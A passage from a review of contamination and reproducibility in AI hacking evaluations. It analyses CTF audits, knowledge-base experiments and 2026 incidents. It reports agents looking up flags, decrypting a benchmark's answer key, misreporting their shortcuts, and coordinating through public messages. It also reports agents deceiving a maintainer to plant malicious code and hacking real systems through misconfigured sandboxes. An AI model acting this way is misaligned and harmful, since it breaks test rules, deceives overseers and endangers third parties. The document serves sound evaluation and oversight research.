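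Han and colleagues also ran the agents without search and with search limited to pages published before the benchmark's release. Those older pages can still help an agent do research, but they can't contain copies of the benchmark. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, but made little difference on GPQA. With the date limit, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell somewhat but stayed well above the scores without search. Some pages lack the information the date filter relies on, so the results may have included a few newer pages.

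The same design would suit CTF tasks, since every competition has a date. An evaluator could compare an offline agent, one limited to pages from before the competition, and one with the whole web. Any gain from the older pages would mostly reflect research. Any further gain from the whole web would mostly reflect write-ups, though newer pages can also contain useful general techniques.

The experiment is now hard to repeat because the researchers, after finding copies of HLE on Hugging Face, asked for several of them to be removed or restricted. That protects the benchmark, but a team that repeated the test today might find fewer leaks for this reason alone. The choice of search tool also mattered, as agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

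### Adding and removing stored notes

Experiments with knowledge bases have used real security tasks more often, but their results conflict. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, reported large benefits. They assembled 70 vulnerable web applications from two public collections and tested agents with and without a knowledge base of verified attack templates. An agent first had to identify the flaw by its CVE number. If it failed, the researchers gave it the correct number and let it try to exploit the flaw anyway. The exploitation results were:

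| Agent and model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 43 of 70 (61%) | 57 of 70 (81%) |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 38 of 70 (54%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 39 of 70 (56%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 31 of 70 (44%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

The gain is 14 to 16 tasks in every row, which is too consistent to be luck. Five agents tested on 50 of the applications also improved, each by 4 to 12 tasks.

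The notes probably matched the tasks closely. Yu and colleagues prepared standard background information along with the 70 applications, and agents became much better at naming the exact CVE when they had these notes. Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro, for example, went from 38 correct identifications to 61. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does much better with a template for the flaw it faces, but not how much general hacking notes would help, because the researchers emptied the store without comparing results with and without it.

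Giving an agent the CVE number in the task description can make a test much easier. Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent without notes failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once it had the number. These cases appear to come from the five agents' 250 attempts on the smaller set. If so, the agents would have succeeded in 91 attempts (36%) unaided and 142 (57%) with the number supplied where needed.

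Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, found little benefit from notes. They removed the knowledge bases from six hacking agents and tested them with the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, on 22 web challenges from the XBOW collection. Harder challenges earned more points. The published subtotals fit two runs per challenge, with 2, 3 or 5 points for each success depending on difficulty, which makes it possible to work out how many successes lie behind each change:

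| Agent | Score with notes | Score without | Change in successful runs, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −2 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 | −2 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 0 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +2 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | +2 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +7 |

Most of these changes in score are tiny, although Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases often do harm. LuaN1ao's score rose by seven points because it had one more successful run on an easy challenge and one more on a hard challenge. If outcomes vary by chance as much as they did in *Every Model Cheats*, changes of up to about six successful runs would not be unusual. Only Cruiser's improvement is larger than that.

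Judging by the logs, the notes made so little difference because the agents often did not consult them. LuaN1ao completed a retrieval in half of its 44 runs and Cruiser in only nine. Peng and colleagues attribute Cruiser's poor results with the notes to a list of example passwords, which kept it trying the wrong ones at login pages. That is plausible for some of the runs, but the notes would have had to spoil most of those nine to explain the whole change, so luck probably contributed too.

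The two experiments' results may differ mainly because of how well the notes matched the task. CyberStrikeAI, which appears in both, gained 15 successes out of 70 from templates for known flaws when it used Gemini 3 Pro, but nothing measurable from its own knowledge base on the XBOW challenges. On one XBOW challenge that does involve a known CVE, CTFSOLVER succeeded with a ready-made attack script from its store and failed without it. The experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

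Notes can help on CTF challenges too. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that its agent, CTFAgent, fully solved 14 fewer InterCode-CTF challenges without the retrieval system that supplied its hints. Results on the NYU tasks also got worse. On some challenges, the agent without hints did worse than the plain baseline.

Small experiments can easily miss a benefit from extra documentation. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) tested an agent with four amounts of documentation, using 45 runs for each. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with the least documentation and 39 of 45 with the most, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper rightly notes that this doesn't prove the documentation made no difference. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, about 9 percentage points, would have required roughly 290 independent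 runs for each amount.

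## What audits of test logs found

Evaluators can also check completed runs for solutions that the agent looked up. An agent's log records its commands, its searches and the pages it received, so it usually shows whether a flag came from an attack or from a write-up. Published estimates of how often agents take or attempt such shortcuts range from 0.3% to 37%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted and which tools the agents had.

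### How an audit works

A single run can contain hundreds of messages, and a large evaluator has thousands of runs, so people can't read everything. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a procedure in which language models read the transcripts first. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count, the run's original score, and the intended solution. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and lists the relevant message numbers. CAISI averaged the ratings, kept detections that scored at least 5, and had people check every successful case before publishing it.

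The reviewers need the intended solution because CTF organisers hide flags in many different places. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), the reviewer models raised many false alarms on CTF tasks until they had the write-ups to compare with.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a quicker method, which looked for unearned flags using keywords in the command that first displayed the flag. It worked badly, picking out 29.0% of the unearned flags but also 28.2% of the flags that agents had obtained by a real attack. The same command can appear in both cases. For example, `strings ./binary` prints the readable text in a program, which can be part of a proper analysis or can simply reveal a flag that someone left in the file.

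An audit like CAISI's gives a lower bound on the share of runs that contain a looked-up solution, because people remove false alarms from the flagged runs but nobody reads the rest for missed cases. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their reviewer model missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three cases that the first had missed.

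*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends that people also read a sample of the unflagged logs to estimate how many cases the reviewers miss. When cheating is rare, the sample has to be large. If people read 300 unflagged logs and find no cheating, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged logs that contain it is still about $3/300 = 1\%$, more than three times the rate CAISI reported for Cybench.

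### Solutions found online in CAISI's logs

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that the realistic setting wouldn't offer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats this term as a synonym for search-time contamination, but CAISI's term is broader because it also covers leaks inside the sandbox. CAISI had such a leak itself when someone accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could reach, and agents found it. Blocking internet access would not have prevented this leak.

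Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's audit in late 2025, report that agents passed by finding a solution online in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. CAISI found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded write-ups with `curl`, searched the text for "HTB", which matched the flag format, and submitted the result in its next turn. CAISI found no such case for the other nine models it names, which include Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

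The problem was more concentrated than the average shows. Four cases at a rate of 0.3% imply roughly 1,300 logs. If CAISI had divided these evenly among the eleven models, each would have had about 120 runs, and GPT-5's rate would have been 2.5%. An evaluator testing only GPT-5 would therefore have had much more reason to worry than one testing only Claude models.

In CAISI's security tests, knocking out the target server was a more common shortcut than looking up answers. In 4.8% of the logs from its internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent passed by disabling the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw. GPT-4o did this by sending the server endless random data. Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

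### Lookups and exposed flags in other CTF runs

In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues published the Meerkat study, an audit of several agent benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), from four models, involved searching for public write-ups or overwriting tests. CAISI's rate of 0.3% is a share of all its logs, including failures, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If a quarter of CAISI's runs had passed, its rate would be 1.2% of passes, and the Meerkat rate would be about three times as high instead of eleven.

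Milner and colleagues checked how agents obtained 1,056 flags on four CTF benchmarks, including Cybench. They ran six models in D-CIPHER, which has no web search tool by default but does have a command line. Two reviewer models labelled each step of every run, and security researchers rechecked a tenth of the labels and decided the unclear cases. By this count, 72.9% of the flags followed an actual attack and 10.9% came from sound reasoning without one. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench alone that share was 31.0%.

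Most of those unsupported flags, 151 of them, were exposed somewhere in the task. In another 17 cases, the agent recalled the flag from training or looked it up online. People traced nine of these to training, which leaves eight lookups, or fewer than 1% of all the flags. An exposed flag stays in the same place in every rerun, so the score is misleading but still reproducible, unlike a score that depends on a looked-up flag.

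At least one of the lookups followed a fault in the test. On a Cybench web task called Back to the Past, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target server because the server's address didn't resolve. It then read the write-up in the organisers' public GitHub repository and submitted the flag, getting credit for the task without ever contacting the server. Without internet access, it would probably have failed, and the failure might have led someone to notice the fault.

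### What AISI's models tried, and what they admitted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to check runs of its own cyber tests for cheating, and counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. This includes searching the web for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and trying to get the answer out of the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

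With 475 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. They probably are, but some of the 67 flagged runs may be false alarms. AISI tuned the monitor to reduce false alarms but doesn't describe a human check of every flagged run.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently mention the shortcuts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model mentioned the action but called it allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding of the rules. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, so an auditor has to look at what the agent did. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question, and GPT-5.6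 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of cases.

These attempts don't necessarily affect AISI's published scores. AISI says that people review the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught. This is a stronger safeguard than most published scores have. Kouremetis and colleagues read the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate hacking ability, and none of the four reports checking those results for cheating. However, outsiders can't verify AISI's statement, and it covers only cheating that a reviewer would recognise. AISI also doesn't say whether it counts a run as a failure or repeats it when it catches a model cheating, which can change the score.

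### Why the rates range from 0.3% to 37%

The highest rate comes from the controlled experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues. With no anti-cheating rule, 37.1% of the passes came from runs in which the agent had at least tried to find the solution. They compare this with "0.3–3.4% of traces" in earlier audits, but the three figures have different denominators:

| Source | What the auditors counted | Out of | Rate |
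|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes with a solution found online | All Cybench logs | 0.3% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags looked up or recalled from training | Flags obtained on four benchmarks | 1.6% |
| Stein and colleagues | Passes with a looked-up write-up or overwritten tests | Successful Cybench runs | 3.4% |
| AISI | Attempts at any prohibited shortcut | All runs analysed | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Passes with any attempt to find the solution | All passes on 23 Cybench tasks | 37.1% |

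CAISI divided by all runs. Doing the same for the 78 passes behind the 37.1% figure gives 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. The difference in denominators therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier cheating rates may have been lower because other evaluators had rules against cheating. But CAISI says that its Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs either, so prompts can't explain the rest of the difference in rates.

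The prompt does seem to explain much of the gap with AISI, whose tasks come with rules. Three models appear in both studies, and the share of runs with an attempted shortcut can be compared directly:

| Model | AISI | Kouremetis: no rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

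AISI's average for the three models is 11.5%, which is between the experiment's averages for the two prompts with rules, 20.3% under the standard prompt and 5.8% under the severe one. With no rule, the experiment's average is 40.6%. Each percentage from the experiment comes from only 23 runs, but the two studies' results are close enough to be consistent.

The agents' tools probably also matter a great deal. The experiment also included five of the six models that Milner and colleagues tested. When these models had a web search tool and no rule, 21 of their 68 passes (31%) came from runs in which they tried to find the solution. In D-CIPHER, lookups account for less than 1% of the flags. The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tools, the prompts, the tasks or the counting. CAISI's agents likewise had to reach the web through a command line or a Python script. A model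 is more likely to search when search is one of its listed tools.

The counting rules also differ in the same direction. Kouremetis and colleagues counted even unsuccessful searches for a write-up, while CAISI counted only passes that resulted from the solution the agent found. Milner and colleagues' rule is narrower still in one respect, because an agent that reads a write-up and then carries out the attack it describes would count as having earned the flag, whereas the experiment's rule counts that run as cheating.

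Newer models may also look things up more, but the evidence is mixed. The only two models with successful lookups in CAISI's logs were among the newest it had tested. However, AISI and Kouremetis and colleagues found no clear link between a model's ability and its attempts to look things up. These findings are compatible, because a weak model may search for a write-up just as often but fail to find or use it. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model named in both the CAISI audit and the experiment, had no lookups in either.

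An evaluation's set-up is therefore a better guide to contamination in its published score than any of these rates. If the agent had a search tool, the tasks were old and public, and the prompt did not forbid lookups, as many as a third of the passes could be contaminated. If the agent had only a command line, a few per cent is more likely, though a broken task or a new model could change that.

### Leaked answers and old traces in a web search test

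Some of the most detailed evidence about contamination comes from BrowseComp, a test unrelated to hacking. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are hard to find on the web, so the agent has to be online. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the test after an improved detector flagged answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways. It flagged 11 in the multi-agent version, where a main agent assigns research to other agents.

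Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, so, as with many of the CTF lookups, they didn't need the leak for most of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%, a drop more than three times as large.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* (2026) describes two cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a test and looked for the answer key. After hundreds of failed searches on one question, Claude suspected that the question came from a benchmark and went through the known ones until it identified BrowseComp. The benchmark's designers had encrypted the answers, but the method and the key were in their public code. Claude's web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so Claude found another copy on Hugging Face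 and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed, because the file wasn't in text format or a site required a login. If someone had uploaded a text copy that didn't require a login, some of those failures could have become passes without any change to the model or the questions. Benchmark designers who encrypt their CTF solutions but publish the key would face the same risk.

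Anthropic also found that agents leave traces online just by searching. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, and search engines can then list that page. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares these traces to the scent trails that ants leave for one another. Even if a page contains no answer, the query in its web address can show how an earlier agent broke down the question or what answer it suspected. A later agent that finds the page may follow the earlier agent's guess, whether it is right or wrong.

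An agent can leave traces through a search box alone, without uploading files or posting messages, which makes it harder to treat runs as independent. It is unclear how much the resulting pages change scores. They are probably a smaller problem for CTF tasks than write-ups are, since a half-finished theory is much less useful than a flag. But they accumulate with every run, and the evaluator usually can't delete them.

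### Should looking things up count?

One argument against subtracting lookups from an agent's score is that real attackers use search engines. Forbidding all searching could also lead an evaluator to underestimate the danger. CAISI partly accepts this argument. It considers some internet use it found legitimate, such as reading documentation and consulting FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps with some code-breaking tasks. It also says that full internet access can be the most realistic way to measure the most a model could do.

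Whether a solution found online should count as evidence of hacking ability depends on whether the real target would have a published solution. CTF tasks have write-ups because many people attack the same puzzle at once and then discuss it. A company's own payroll website has no such write-up, so an agent that copies a flag from one has shown that it can search, but not that it could break into the payroll site. For a server running old software with a well-known flaw, a published exploit probably exists, and an agent that finds and adapts it has done what an attacker would do.

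An estimate for a real target should use the earlier pass-rate formula, $s + (1-s)q$, with $q$ set to the chance of finding a usable solution for that target, not to the test's value. With an unaided success rate of $s = 0.30$, an agent would break into custom-built websites 30% of the time if $q$ is zero for them, and into servers with well-known flaws 93% of the time if $q$ is 0.9. The same agent would score 58% on a CTF test if write-ups gave $q = 0.40$, which overstates the danger to the websites and understates the danger to the servers.

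The case against counting looked-up answers as successes is clearest when a benchmark tests whether agents can find new flaws. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover vulnerabilities in mobile apps. In 4 of 124 successful runs, the agent had fetched a public security advisory, each time for the same flaw in the ownCloud app. Ten of the 124 runs had no saved transcript, so there may have been more. Reproducing a flaw from an advisory is a useful skill, but it is weak evidence that the agent could have found the flaw before anyone had described it.

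Counting looked-up answers as successes also makes comparisons unfair. CAISI's *Background* (2025) points out that a loophole penalises models that keep to the evaluator's intent. If two models are equally good at hacking, but one searches for write-ups and the other treats that as cheating, the first will score higher. That difference wouldn't help a company choose a model to test its own systems.

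Even when a lookup is realistic, the score depends on the date of the test. Evaluators who want to count passes that relied on lookups can report results with and without those passes, and save the pages the agent used.

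## What incidents and tests on live networks show

In July 2026, agents in a test by AISI left accounts and messages on the public internet, and agents in other runs found and used them. One of the agents wrote messages specifically for other agents, whereas the traces that Anthropic found in BrowseComp were a by-product of searching.

### Linked runs in AISI's test

AISI tested seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one, in 122 runs, to compare the two ranges, according to its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. The prompt specified which networks the agents could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet.

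On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It then reviewed all the logs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs, which completes the following table:

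| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The 95% confidence interval of 11% to 35% assumes independent runs, but later agents had help from an earlier one. That agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. At least one of the nine runs must have started without such help, so the share of runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope without another agent's lead could be anywhere from 1 in 43 (2%) to 9 in 43 (21%).

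Testing one company's model also affected a test of another's. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of the first of its two unsanctioned actions, used an access token (a kind of password for programs) that another lab's agent had left in public. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a week when nobody was testing Mythos 5, there would have been no token to find, and the model might have had a cleaner record. Its second action, putting a server from its test machine on the public internet, didn't obviously depend on the token.

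Resetting the test machines between runs would not have prevented this, because an account on someone else's website survives the reset. In RAND's tests, where one model built on another's progress, the shared material was on the target, which an evaluator can restore from a saved copy.

The runs also differed in ways unrelated to the internet. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a configuration error in several runs marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, so the prompt left those agents with no permitted solution. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, although some agents with correct instructions also broke them. AISI stopped all the runs at once, so any still going had less time than the rest. This could matter because one run lasted more than 30 hours.

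Nobody can recreate the original conditions on the live web. AISI rightly worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of this took place, to remove what the agents had left behind, since some of it was malicious. A team that used AISI's ranges, prompts and model snapshots would now test without those traces. Its agents could also find several published accounts of the incident, which the original agents couldn't.

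### Replaying the incident in a simulation

AISI couldn't repeat the test unchanged without putting real people at risk again, so it replayed part of it offline. AISI (2026) introduced this work in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold regularly replaces older messages with a summary. The researchers produced this summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up a realistic response to each command, using information from the original logs. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model whether the maintainer was a real person and whether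 attacking them was in scope.

The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

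The replay is a good way to test causes because everything before the chosen moment stays the same except for the edit, so a difference in behaviour must come from the edit or from chance. A live test lacks that control because the web changes between runs. AISI can repeat the replay as long as it has access to the model and the simulator, but outside teams can't, because the results depend on unredacted transcripts that only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic may read. AISI is also giving access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

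But the replay starts after the agent has chosen its target and prepared the attack, so it can't show how often an agent would get that far. It also follows one agent at a time, so it can't show how agents came to find one another's traces.

To find out whether the problem was wider than one run, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an agent could go after an unrelated third party. Anthropic had already done something similar for a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often three models took severely harmful actions in a simulated version of that incident. The two sets of results are far apart for the newer models:

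| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to a third party | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst of the three, and that ranking is probably reliable. The rates depend heavily on the scenario and on what counts as harmful. Anthropic's scenario had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI's scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts, so its 60% applies to agents that are already stuck. Neither percentage estimates how often Mythos 5 would act harmfully in an ordinary test.

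The models' suspicions further complicate the comparison. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs, and the researchers left it out of the replay. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on a live network. The newer Anthropic models suspected instead that AISI was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. They raised this possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

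### Offline tests that had a connection

AISI knew that its agents were online, but in other tests in 2026 the evaluators wrongly believed that the agents were offline. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about one such case. According to OpenAI, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the web. The fictional target in one task happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Irregular paused the tests and alerted those affected. It also reported related incidents involving other labs.

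The four incidents Anthropic describes presumably belong to the same group. They cover seven runs, in tests built by a single outside partner. In all four, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. One incident consists of four runs of the same task by Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same real company each time because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. An evaluator who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have judged the test very reliable.

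Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, it discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Anyone who relied on the description of the January test would therefore have believed for about seven months that it had run offline. A paper that reports "no internet access" may likewise describe what the researchers intended rather than what the agent had, unless they checked the connection.

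Correcting the error creates another problem for anyone repeating the test. Closing the connection gives the agent the test the designers intended, but that change alone may make its score differ from the original.

The same summer, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which OpenAI treats as a separate incident. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models hacked real organisations.

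### The case for testing on live networks

AISI says it allowed internet access because agents needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would have the internet too. The first reason is weak, since an evaluator can supply tools without opening the whole web. The second is much stronger, since an attacker won't disconnect the model, so an offline test may make it look safer than it is.

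But connecting a fictional target to the real internet is not very realistic either. An invented company doesn't have the employees, suppliers and old web pages that an attacker could learn from at a real one, so whatever an agent finds about it online is a coincidence. Such coincidences misled agents in both AISI's test and the Opus 4.7 runs. According to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for names from the simulated network, found an unrelated project with a matching keyword, and decided it was part of the exercise. The false clues also depend on who has registered which names by the date of the test, so they are another input that the evaluator can't hold constant.

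Testing on a real network avoids this mismatch. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and ten human professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The network had the kind of flaws that accumulate when an organisation runs thousands of machines for years, rather than flaws a puzzle designer planted. The result is therefore better evidence about real attacks than a high score on Cybench, at least for networks like this one.

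However, nobody can run the same test again. Another team would need the university's permission and would then find a different network, because staff replace machines, install updates and fix the flaws that testers report. To keep the comparison between participants fair, the university could leave harmless flaws in place until everyone has finished, but it can't responsibly leave serious ones open for years so that other researchers can check the result. The test also included only ten professionals, and a different ten might have done better or worse.

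In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, seek a compromise between repeatability and realism. They argue that benchmarks are repeatable partly because they leave out what makes real penetration testing hard, such as deciding where to look on a large target with many possible flaws. Their protocol therefore scores an agent on the real flaws it reports instead of on whether it captures a flag.

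The evaluators first list the flaws they know about in the target. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list and marks every entry the finding could match. An algorithm then pairs findings with entries so that each entry counts at most once, which stops an agent from getting extra credit for reporting the same flaw repeatedly. Some unmatched findings will be real flaws missing from the list, so experts periodically review them and add the real ones.

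Adding flaws to the list changes old scores. Suppose the list has 20 flaws and an agent reports 12 findings, of which eight match. Its precision is 67% (8 of 12) and its recall is 40% (8 of 20). If experts then confirm three of the other four findings, the list grows to 23 flaws, and the agent's precision rises to 92% and its recall to 48%. A second agent that had found eight flaws from the old list and none of the new ones drops from 40% recall to 35% without being rerun.

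This loss of repeatability is fairly easy to repair. An evaluator can save the agents' reports, number each version of the list, and rescore every agent when the list changes. Conde and colleagues recommend automatic rescoring and have published their code and an annotated list. It is much harder to recover the earlier state of a changed web page or a patched network than an old version of a list.

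Conde and colleagues also recommend reporting the combined findings of several runs. The arithmetic is the same as for the best of three attempts at a CTF task, with flaws in place of tasks. Suppose a target has ten flaws, and one agent finds the same five every time while another has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on each run. Both average five flaws per run, but after three runs the first agent has still found only five, while the second has found 8.75 on average. A company that can afford three runs would do better with the less consistent agent. Low repeatability between single runs is therefore not always a fault in the agent, though it makes the agent harder to measure.

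This arithmetic assumes independent runs, so it fails if agents leave notes for one another, as they did in AISI's test. Conde and colleagues also suggest testing agents with memory of earlier runs, but as a separate condition that the evaluator chooses. In AISI's test, only some agents had access to earlier agents' material, and nobody had planned this.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. It also planned extra checks that task instructions are correct and that an agent can solve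 each task by the intended route.

All these changes should make the tests easier to repeat, even though AISI made them mainly for safety. If agents can't write to public websites, they can't leave anything there for later agents to find. Correct prompts also mean all runs attempt the same task.

However, the changes make AISI's new scores hard to compare with its old ones. If a model scores lower in November 2026 than Mythos 5 did in July, it may be worse at hacking, or it may have lacked a tool or tutorial available on the open web. AISI could separate these explanations by running an older model under the new rules and comparing the result with that model's earlier score. Live monitoring can also affect scores, because an agent may fail a task it would otherwise have passed if the monitor blocks a legitimate command. Evaluators who use a monitor should therefore report how often it intervened.

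In October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre gave similar advice in voluntary guidance on test environments. According to CyberScoop, the guidance tells testers to search their systems for places where agents could leave notes and work together in secret. Following this advice will also help testers judge whether their runs are independent.

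### How often does this happen?

The incident reports don't give a usable rate. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8%) contained unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000 transcripts (0.004%). These rates are barely comparable because all of AISI's agents had an open connection and a hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every transcript in which Claude might have been able to get online. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

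The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them and how. AISI's agent set off an alarm because it used an anonymity network, and a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. CyberScoop reports that researchers at AI companies have said hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have taken place over the summer of 2026, but this figure is a guess that includes undiscovered cases.

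The explanations in early reports can be wrong as well. On 30 July, Anthropic said Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had written in its reasoning. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic considered that claim too strong. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

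A single case can still disprove a general assumption. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. One run showed that at least one of them did. Similarly, one reused token shows that separate test machines do not guarantee independent runs when the agents share the internet. To measure how much this changes scores, an evaluator would have to run many batches, some with the traces left in place and some without, which is only acceptable on a simulated internet.

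## Sandboxed environments and versioned tools

An evaluator who keeps an agent off the live web can save nearly everything the agent touches and restore it for the next run. The main exception is a model hosted by its provider. Most of the work is ordinary software engineering, but it has many parts, and a mistake in one of them can give the agent internet access or reveal the flag.

### Freezing the software

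Each container in a test starts from an image, a packaged copy of the files and programs it needs. People usually request an image by name and tag, such as `python:3.12-bookworm`. The publisher can move the tag to a newer image at any time, so two teams that use the same tag a year apart may get different software.

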